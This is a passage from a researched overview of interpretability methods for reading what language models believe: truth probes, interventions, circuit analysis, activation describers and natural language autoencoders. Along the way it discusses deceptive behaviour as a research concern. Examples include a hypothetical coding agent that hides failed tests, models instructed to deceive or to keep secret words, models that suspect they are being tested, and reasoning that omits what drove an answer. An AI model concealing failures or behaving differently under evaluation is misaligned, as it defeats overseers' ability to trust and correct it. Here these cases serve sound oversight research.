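The last row of the table matters most for oversight because there the model has information that people don't. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined this problem in a 2021 report and called it eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI system runs a data centre and has worked out from the power consumption that a temperature sensor is broken and the servers are overheating. The people who label its training data see only the sensor. They want a probe that reports whether the system takes "the servers are at a safe temperature" to be true.

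Two probes would fit the labels equally well. One tracks what the system has concluded about the servers, and the other tracks what a person looking at the sensor would conclude, which a system trained to predict or please people has good reason to represent. The probes agree whenever the sensor works. When it breaks, the second probe wrongly indicates that the servers are safe. The labellers make the same mistake, so more labels of the same kind won't help.

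Burns and colleagues hoped to avoid this by using logical consistency instead of labels. They thought researchers could make progress on the problem with existing models, whereas Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. But logical consistency can't distinguish the two probes either, because the person's opinions about the servers may be just as consistent as the system's. Levinstein and Herrmann generalize the argument. For any statement *x* and property *P*, the probability that *x* is true and has *P*, plus the probability that this is not so, equals 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore satisfy the same law as a probe for truth.

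Burns has suggested that a model may have only a few features that behave like truth, in which case researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs could pass the test.

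The remaining option is to train a probe on cases that people can check and hope it also works on cases they can't. Bao and colleagues regard their results as encouraging for this approach, since probes trained on simple statements also worked on combinations of statements and on question answering. But people knew the answers in all of those tests. The approach also needs probes trained on easy problems to work on hard ones, and Poulis and colleagues found that probes were weakest there. The model may not have computed the harder answers, in which case there was no belief to find. For the lists of five cities, though, a probe trained on the right examples scored 0.82, which suggests that much of the information was present and the probe trained on shorter lists had failed to detect it.

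## Tests of whether a network uses what a probe reads

A probe can recover the right answer from a network's activations even when the network gives the wrong one. In one experiment from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to report one of about 50 possible values. When it reported a wrong value, a probe on the last layer still found the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

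Whether a network uses what a probe reads can also differ between layers and between models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared probes with interventions in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. A probe worked at every layer, but changing the activation had by far the most effect around layer 5, and the probe's scores did not reflect this difference. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studied how models encode the broader category that a concept belongs to. In two Llama models, changing the directions it identified also changed the models' predictions. In Qwen3-14B, the category was often readable, but the same kind of change had little effect.

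*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that even a probe that detects the right property, rather than a correlate, may be reading information that later layers never use. In that case, the probe's accuracy is poor evidence of what the network believes, at least if a belief has to affect what the network does.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) gives four criteria for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

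Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. They considered asking for reasonable beliefs instead, since a model trained on false text could reasonably believe falsehoods, but decided that reasonableness was too hard to test. But researchers can only check accuracy on settled questions. They can't include "humans have free will" in a test set, even though they might want to know whether a model believes it.

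Coherence covers logical consistency as well as how a model handles rephrased and combined sentences. Researchers can test it without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that treated it as both even and odd would be incoherent. The probe's readings should also match for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", because both sentences describe the same situation.

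Uniformity requires one way of decoding to work for every subject, and is partly a matter of convenience. If a model represented truth along one direction for cities and the opposite direction for numbers, it might still track truth, but a researcher couldn't read its beliefs about a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect this criterion to become easier to meet as tools improve. A method that decoded simple statements from early layers and compound ones from later layers could count as uniform if it reliably predicted which layers to use.

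Use is the hardest to test, because what a model does with a belief depends on its aims. Having more true beliefs helps both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, but the two will say opposite things.

A direction in layer 10 might separate true from false statements about geography, including negated and combined ones, but fail on arithmetic and have no effect on any later layer. It would be accurate and coherent within geography, but it would not be uniform across subjects, and the network would not use it. Another direction might make the model more likely to answer "True" to any statement on any subject, yet carry no information about which statements are true.

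### Harding's conditions

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns the usual conditions on representation (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) into experiments. The experiments concern simpler contents than beliefs, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. A successful probe is enough to establish the information condition, but testing the other two requires interventions.

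To test use, a researcher removes the information and checks whether the output gets worse. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers decode it. Harding's solution is to let probes stand in for them. If *a*(*h*) is the altered activation, then every plausible probe *g* for the property should become less certain,

*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*)),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A probe that gives "singular" 99% and "plural" 1% has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and one that gives each 50% has an entropy of 1 bit. Meanwhile, probes for other properties should give nearly the same output as before. In practice a researcher can train only some of the possible probes and check only some of the other properties, so any real experiment approximates this standard.

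The output must also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If the intervention removes information about number, the split should move towards 50–50. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, it may do worse at its task, but the intervention has changed the tense without affecting number.

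In Harding's test for misrepresentation, a researcher instead tries to correct a model's error by changing the representation suspected of causing it. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation so that the probes read "noun". If BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the result supports the suspicion.

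*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out misrepresentation as a separate condition, and Herrmann and Levinstein consider the condition redundant for beliefs, because a state that represents truth can always assign a statement the wrong truth value. Whether or not the condition is needed, testing for misrepresentation is worthwhile for belief readings, because a state that tracks the truth can be distinguished from one that tracks the model's opinion only on questions the model gets wrong.

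### A test of all four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria together. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its results, and on the outputs of single attention heads. A head is one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel, so its output contains only a small part of what the layer adds.

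Large models did well on accuracy, and steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it by testing probes on datasets they weren't trained on and by using calibrated probes, whose scores can be read as probabilities (about 80% of the statements scored at 0.8 are true). The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play a modest version of belief's role.

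These results don't all count equally against the worry about coincidental overlap.

| Criterion | Result | How features that the network hasn't joined could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong in large models | "Paris" and "France" often occur together, and sentences that join them are often true |
| Use | Steering reliably changes behaviour | Several separate features can each push the output the same way |
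| Uniformity | Consistent directions after varied training | A general property, such as sounding familiar, applies to every subject |
| Coherence | Moderate | Difficult, if the test includes the same concepts in different arrangements |

Coherence bears most directly on integration, but the evidence on it is the weakest. Accuracy also bears on integration if the dataset contains the same concepts in different arrangements. In Marks and Tegmark's comparisons, for example, swapping the numbers in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" turns a false statement into a true one, so a probe that classifies both versions correctly must be reading something that depends on the arrangement.

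When a text contains one true statement and one false one, the network needs some way to link each truth value to its statement. Probes trained on one sentence at a time can't show whether the network makes this link.

### Which part of a truth probe affects the answer

Successful steering also doesn't show that every part of a truth direction affects the output, because the direction mixes many features and perhaps only some of them do. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) decomposed the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had to answer "True" or "False" to factual statements while under an instruction to deceive.

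Researchers applied a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 entries at layer 20. They ranked the entries once by how closely each entry's direction lined up with the probe, and once by how much a small change in the entry would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared only two of their top 16 entries and 22 of their top 200.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed entries from the activation and let the model continue. Removing 16 entries that ranked highly on both lists changed the answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. Removing the probe-only entries changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones, so a large change in a belief reading can accompany a small change in behaviour. When they chose the entries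 using half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for the shared entries against 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared entries changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the entries control the output. The entries do control it, but by Harding's standard the consistency is weak evidence that they represent truth. Removing information about which statements are true should make the answers depend less on the facts, with changes in both directions. Removing entries that simply promote the word "True" would produce mostly changes from "True" to "False".

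### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Researchers can intervene more precisely when they study a single fact than when they study a general truth direction. For example, if a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris", they can target that fact by patching, steering or editing.

Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A researcher might save the activation for "Colosseum" and use it to replace the one for "Tower". If the model now answers "Rome", the copied activation contained what the model needed to tell the two buildings' locations apart.

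In 2022 Meng and colleagues developed a version called causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*:

1. They ran the model on the prompt and saved every activation.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject, here "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gave the right answer.
3. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one saved activation, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered.

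If "Paris" had a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the noisy run and 0.45 with one activation restored, that activation would have an effect of 0.40. In GPT-2 XL, restoring activations had the largest effect in the middle layers at the last word of the subject and in the late layers at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues inferred that the small networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention then carries the result to the end of the prompt.

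The researcher could instead steer the model by adding the average difference between its activations for landmarks in Rome and for landmarks in Paris. The effects of patching and steering both last for a single run.

Editing changes the weights, so the effect is permanent. Meng and colleagues treated one of the weight matrices in a middle layer, *W*, as a lookup table. The words "Eiffel Tower" produce a vector *k*, the key, and *Wk* is the information that the matrix returns. To make it return a new vector *v*, one that leads the model to say "Rome", the simplest change is

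*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ/(*k*ᵀ*k*).

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. For another key *m*, the output changes in proportion to *k*ᵀ*m*, which is zero if the keys are perpendicular. The published method also corrects for how keys overlap in ordinary text. After such an edit, the model usually places the tower in Rome even when the question is worded differently.

### How a successful intervention can mislead

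The edited model may not believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, even if it says so. Someone who believed that would also expect to find the tower in Italy, and wouldn't recommend it to a visitor with a day to spend in Paris. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) tested whether several editing methods also change related facts, using about 5,000 edits. For example, an edit that makes Jack the son of Johnny should also make him the brother of Johnny's daughter. The methods often failed to make these further changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the changes to the weights.

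People don't draw every consequence of what they believe, so a network's failure to draw one doesn't prove that it lacks the belief. But an edit that changes only the answers to one family of questions looks more like a change to a stored phrase than to a belief.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found almost no relation between the layers where causal tracing locates a fact and the layers where edits work best. Editing a layer that tracing had not marked could often overwrite the fact. Tracing looks for a place where restoring information is enough to bring back the old answer, while an edit needs only a place where new information can override it. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the network kept the original fact.

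*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an intervention can work through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions of length one. Along *u*, the activation is 1 for landmarks in Paris and −1 for landmarks in Rome, but no later layer responds to *u*. Along *v*, the activation is always 0 on ordinary text, but a negative value would make later layers produce the answer "Rome".

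Now a researcher patches along *d* = (*u* + *v*)/√2. The Eiffel Tower's activation measures 1/√2 along *d*, and the Colosseum's measures −1/√2. Replacing the first value with the second subtracts √2 *d*, which equals *u* + *v*, so the activation goes from (1, 0) to (0, −1) and the model answers "Rome". The change along *u* had no effect on the answer, and *v* carried no information until the patch added it. The experiment still seems to show that *d* carries the location, because *d* separates the two cities and changing it changes the answer.

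Makelov and colleagues found examples of this in real models and linked it to the type of edit Meng and colleagues use, which would help explain why edits succeed in unexpected layers. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition is too broad, because some explanations everyone would accept also count as illusions under it. Even so, the example gives researchers a reason to check whether the altered activation resembles any the model produces on ordinary text.

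### Maps that fit any algorithm

More ambitious studies test whether a network implements a whole algorithm, rather than whether it uses one feature. The researcher proposes the algorithm's intermediate variables, such as "which city the landmark is in", and specifies how the network's activations encode them. In an interchange intervention, the researcher sets one variable to the value it would have for a different input, both in the algorithm and in the network, and checks whether the two outputs agree. Feng and Steinhardt's tag-swapping experiments use the same logic.

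These tests prove less when the map is very flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that gives the same outputs, some map aligns the two perfectly. The main assumptions are that different inputs lead to different activations, and that the later layers can produce every possible output from some activation. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from the activation, work out what the algorithm would do after the intervention, and supply an activation that makes the network give that output, so the researcher credits the network with work done by the map.

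The problem also appears in experiments. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They trained flexible maps on language models that still had random weights and so had learned nothing, and the interventions gave the predicted answer 100% of the time.

Restricting the map to linear functions removes this problem of finding structure that isn't there, and most published work does so. But linear maps can miss information that networks encode nonlinearly, and there are known examples, such as the days of the week. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity that a map needs may be evidence about the network even when the map's success isn't.

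### Whether an explanation is unique

Several explanations can also pass the same causal tests, even with simple maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed "exactly one of the two inputs is true". One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for the first without the second, or the second without the first.

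Only two candidate algorithms were tried on this network, and both matched it perfectly, each in several places. A search that started from parts of the network instead found many different circuits (subsets of its neurons and connections) that reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. The field's usual tests gave no basis for choosing between these alternatives.

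*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) has an even simpler example. An input *X* is 0 or 1. Two nodes, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone reproduces the network's behaviour when the other is set to 0. Looking for the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because the two circuits are the same size. Intervening on one node at a time shows that only the circuit with both nodes behaves like the network. For example, when *X* = 1, setting *A* to 0 leaves the full network's output at 1 but changes the output of the circuit containing only *A* to 0.

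Backups like these also make interventions that have no effect hard to interpret. Someone who removed *A* from the full network would see no change and might conclude that the network doesn't use *A*. Language models show similar behaviour, known as the Hydra effect, in which other components make up for one that a researcher has removed.

Several studies have examined whether the problem persists outside toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proved that superposition allows several circuits with little in common to reproduce the same behaviour almost equally well, because there are so many combinations of components that some are bound to add up to nearly the same result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but concluded that they carried out the same function, which would make the problem fairly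 harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, concluded that the circuits it found were not interchangeable, even though each came from a defensible method of analysis.

A test's result can depend as much on the method as on the network. Circuits often change when researchers paraphrase the prompts, according to work that *Certified Circuits* (2026) reviews. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in language models from three families. In one of its studies, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with values from other texts. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If this holds for beliefs, readings will be most ambiguous when the model is unsure.

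Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that predicts behaviour or lets them control it, without requiring that it be unique. That is enough for some purposes. For example, an overseer who wants to turn off a behaviour doesn't need to know which of two equivalent circuits is the real one. But the explanations "the model believes this is a test" and "the model is imagining a test" may predict the same behaviour in every case tried so far and different behaviour after deployment.

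### What would support a specific belief

In the coding agent example, a probe might indicate that the agent believes the login test failed. If a researcher changes the activation so that the probe reads "passed", and the agent then moves on to its next task, this is some evidence that the agent used the state the probe reads. But the result would be the same if the probe were reading a feature for "something is wrong" or "keep working".

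To be evidence of the specific belief, the change should affect how the agent responds to the login failure but not to other failures. If the login and payment tests have both failed, the agent should stop trying to repair the login code but keep repairing the payment code. If the researcher swaps which test failed, the agent's behaviour should swap too. This swap tests integration, because both versions involve the same concepts.

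The effects should also depend on the agent's goal. Once it believes the login test passed, an agent whose goal is working code should leave the login file alone, and an agent whose goal is to hide its failures should stop concealing that test's result. The same change in belief should produce both effects, whereas a feature that merely promotes some action would push both agents toward that action. The change shouldn't alter what the agent says it would do *if* the login test had failed, because there it is only supposing the failure.

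Finally, the researcher has to rule out the technical failures by fixing a simple map in advance, testing it on new texts, comparing the change to the activation with random changes of the same size, and keeping the altered activation within the range the model normally produces. If the change has no effect, the researcher has to look for backup mechanisms before concluding that the agent doesn't use the state.

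No published experiment meets all these conditions for a specific proposition. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) comes close to meeting one of them. It steered models along a direction that tracks whether a model takes its own answer to be correct. Steering towards "incorrect" made the models more likely to retract the answer, encouraged further checking, and changed what they attended to. These effects fit together, so they are better evidence of belief than a switch from "True" to "False", but a general feature for doubt could also explain them. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly argues that steering experiments on emotion show that a state affects behaviour but not that it plays the role of an emotion.

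Friedman and Duede raise a difficulty that would remain even if an experiment met every condition above. A state of acceptance can also be accurate, coherent and uniform, and it guides action just as a belief does. For example, the agent may treat the login test as failed because that is the safer assumption, without believing that it failed. To distinguish acceptance from belief, an experimenter would have to change the stakes while keeping the evidence the same. If the agent stops treating the test as failed once a needless repair becomes expensive, it had probably only accepted that the test failed.

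## Tools that describe a network's states in words

A probe can test only for the property its trainers chose. Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to describe in ordinary English what another model's activations encode. These activation describers produce whole sentences, such as "the user is probably a Russian speaker", which have a structure that a list of features lacks. But a describer is a fluent language model and would produce well-formed sentences from almost any input, so that structure may come from the describer rather than the network it describes.

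### Asking one model about another

In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions about activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers for this task on a much wider range of questions. To query one, a researcher runs the observed model on a text and saves some activations from one of its layers. The describer's prompt contains a placeholder for each saved activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the describer's second layer, the program changes the activation *h* at each placeholder to

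*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖,

where *v* is the saved activation and ‖*v*‖ is its length. This adds *v*, rescaled to the length of *h*. The describer then answers the question without seeing the text.

The describer starts as a copy of the observed model and trains on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions ("What is the assistant's tone?"), and some are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the task is to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the saved activations. All the correct answers come from texts, because nobody has a list of correct answers about what a model's internal states represent.

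The tests required the describer to report information that wasn't in the text. In one, researchers had trained copies of Gemma-2-9B to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The describer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a Llama model followed coded instructions and kept them secret, and the describer scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The describer had never trained on activations from models altered in this way.

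These describers often give an answer even when they can't read one from the network's states. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many answers were too vague to be wrong, and that describers confidently invented details when researchers pressed for them. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, traced part of the poor performance to the scoring. On a test for flattery, a describer that nearly always answered "No" was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when there was flattery, and scoring it by that probability gave an AUROC of 0.83. Repeating a question also helps. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 47% of the time. When the team kept only answers that at least eight of ten attempts agreed on, 94% were right, but only 19% of cases had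 such an answer.

### An autoencoder with text in the middle

A researcher who uses one of these describers has to know what to ask. In May 2026 a team at Anthropic published a method that needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, kept the basic idea of a sparse autoencoder but replaced the list of dictionary entries with a few short passages of English. One model, the describer, turns an activation *h* into a description *z*. A second model, the reconstructor *R*, turns *z* back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

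‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖².

The formula does not require *z* to be true, or even readable. When both models started as plain copies of the observed model, the describer produced nonsense. The team therefore first trained them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read snippets of text and written what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. After this warm start, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the describer for descriptions that the reconstructor could use, raised this to 60–80%.

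The descriptions have led researchers to findings they could confirm in other ways. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. This led the team to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

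The team also used a description to change what the model wrote. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The description must therefore have picked out something that affects the rhyme, but this is weaker evidence that the model had a plan, because the edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse".

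### Where the sentence gets its content

If an activation encodes Alice, Bob, lending and a book, but the network hasn't represented who lent the book to whom, a describer would probably still write "Alice lent Bob a book", because an English sentence about lending needs a subject and an object. It might also reconstruct the text from the activation and draw its own conclusions, or fill gaps from its general knowledge. In all these cases, the description could be true of the text even if the observed model had not represented that claim.

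Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this by removing the activations. They used questions from earlier studies, such as one asking for the currency of a country mentioned in the text. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of question for a describer trained on LatentQA, an untrained copy of the model given the activations, and the same model given only the text.

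| Model | Trained describer | Untrained copy | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The activations gave the describers no advantage. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. When given activations from every word, this method did about as well as the describer on most of the questions. A describer could therefore pass such tests by recovering the text, which researchers call text inversion, and answering from its own knowledge.

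To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as favourite foods and sports, and trained only the observed model on their biographies. When both the people and their attributes were made up, the describers got every question wrong. In another version, the biographies gave people countries or foods that their names would not suggest. The describers' answers fitted the attributes suggested by the names better than those the observed model had learned.

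The team then reversed the roles, so that the describer had learned about the invented people and the observed model had not. The trained describer still gave the "right" attributes 12–45% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were probably lucky guesses, but none could have come from the observed model, which had not learned the attributes.

This is strong evidence against the early describers, but broader training seems to help. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues built their own version of the test, in which the observed model read only "My name is" and an invented name. Their describers identified the person's attributes only about 14% of the time for three open models, up from about 5% without training, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. Since the text gave no other clue, at least some of the answers must have come from what the observed model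 had learned.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found perhaps the best evidence that descriptions contain more than a model can report from the text. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen read either the text or descriptions of its own activations at a few random points in the text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of 32 wordings of the questions. Because Qwen answered in both cases, the advantage can't come only from a stronger reader.

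But the describer may have made the inference itself. The original training recipe begins with summaries by a much stronger model, which could teach a describer to comment on such attributes. Claude Opus 4.8 inferred all three attributes from the text far more accurately than Qwen did, so the text did contain clues to them.

### Swapped descriptions and missing relations

Another check is to swap descriptions between similar texts. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked a separate language model questions about a text it couldn't see. They gave the model either the description of that text's activation or the description for a closely related text with a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentioned only a book and some lending would be equally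 useful whichever text it came from.

The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer when given the right description and the probability it assigned when given the wrong one. In three open models, the score rose from about 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 during the first few hundred training steps, by which point the right description typically made the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as probable as the wrong one did. The descriptions therefore depend on the particular activation and not just on its general topic. However, the 12 sets of questions covered properties such as topic, sentiment and tense, and Lek and colleagues don't report a separate result for who did what to whom. A test made only of pairs like the one about Alice and Bob would show much more about binding. Probes that compare binding tags already pass a version of that test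 for people and countries.

In a larger study, *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for a different kind of relation, between something in a prompt and the model's response. They collected odd behaviour from real conversations and found by experiment what affected it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters *a* and *b*. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether such a change would alter the behaviour. Some versions saw only the conversation, and others could also consult an activation describer, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

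None of the three tools improved the predictions. Their outputs nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour. But for changes to the prompt that did affect behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output contained an explicit claim that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. Opus had to infer the connection from seeing the two mentioned together, much as it would have from a list of features.

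This shows that a tool can describe activations in full sentences and leave out the relation its user needs. The descriptions may still be true. As Bazzani and Mossing suggest, a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

### What the training rewards

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description should not be judged by how well an activation can be rebuilt from it. They imagine a description with two claims, that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, in which case the second could be false or missing without affecting the score. Even if the second claim improves the score, it does so by moving the reconstruction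 closer to the target, which a false statement on a related subject can also do.

Experiments support this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that losing a true claim usually did more damage to the reconstruction than losing a false one. But losing a false claim related to the text also did more damage than losing an unrelated one, as one would expect if closeness were what counted. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which Zhang and Turner varied only the summaries used in the warm start. With ordinary summaries, the share of plausible explanations fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. With deliberately implausible ones, it rose from 0.08% to only 0.7%. Yet Lek and colleagues note that describers with different warm starts reached similar reconstruction accuracy. This suggests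 that a describer can support reconstruction about as well when nearly all of its explanations are implausible.

The describer and reconstructor may sometimes develop wording that helps this reconstructor but not an independent one, which *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their system, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

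The descriptions often contain false details. Lek and colleagues found that 76–93% of the claims in descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models were unsupported or contradicted by the text. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that a real name was coming, but the names it gave were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because a true claim about the model's thinking would also count as unsupported if the text didn't mention it.

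Anthropic's researchers acknowledge these errors and recommend reading descriptions for themes, especially ones that recur over several tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by adding 50 training steps in which another model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised false ones, but using this method throughout training made the descriptions vague. Longer training also made descriptions less useful for some tasks, even while reconstruction kept improving. A model that checks descriptions against the text can't verify claims about what the model being described believes.

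That limitation matters for one of the most prominent uses of these tools, detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled descriptions at 50 points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as "aware" if any description indicated this suspicion. More than 5% of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate was lower in real use. It generally fell when researchers made the test prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model's activations towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered them away from it.

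So the measure tracks something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld reply that this could be the prompts' artificial style or a benchmark's format, and that the describer may have added the idea that the model *believes* it is in a test. The steering experiment doesn't rule this out, because the researchers derived the steering direction by comparing a prompt about testing with one that wasn't. The direction could represent the general idea of a test without any belief about the present conversation.

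### Reasoning that the model writes itself

A model's written reasoning is already in words, but it too may not reflect the process that led to the answer. In experiments that Šekrst and Geld review, researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the answer often stayed the same. In others, a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, but the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

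Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured when a model settles on an answer. They gave Qwen3-4B simple problems, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and told it to write several lines before a verdict of "yes" or "no". At each token they calculated

δ = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no),

using the probabilities that the model would give the two verdicts if it had to continue with one of them immediately. A δ of 2 means that "yes" has about 88% of the combined probability. They counted the model as settled once it favoured its eventual answer at least this strongly and never switched sides again before the verdict.

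In every run of the main experiments, the model gave the answer it had favoured just before its verdict. On the standard version of the problem about even numbers, the verdict appeared after about 43 tokens on average, but the favoured answer had stopped changing about 17 tokens earlier. By then the model had written more than half of its response, and that text may well have helped it find the answer. When the problem was to compare two sums, the verdict came after 37 tokens, and the favoured answer had stopped changing about 31 tokens earlier. The model had written only five or six tokens by then, so most of the reasoning came after the favoured answer was settled.

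On the comparison problems, the model got ten of 64 answers wrong, and eight of those wrong answers were settled in advance. The measure therefore tracks what the model will answer, not whether the answer is true. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to measure belief. Steering activations to change δ didn't reliably change the final answer. These were also very easy problems for a small model, and on a hard problem that takes pages of working, the answer may depend much more on the written steps.

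If a reader treats a model's written reasoning as a record of its thinking, it matters more whether the steps described produced the answer than when the model settled on it. A model can settle early and then correctly describe how it got there, or settle late after writing steps that had no influence on the answer.

### Reports of inner states

A model can also be asked to report on its own state. Researchers usually can't check such a report, because they don't know what state the model was in. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025), Jack Lindsey created a known state by adding a direction for a chosen concept to a model's activations, then tested whether the model could report the concept. Models sometimes reported a change and named the right concept.

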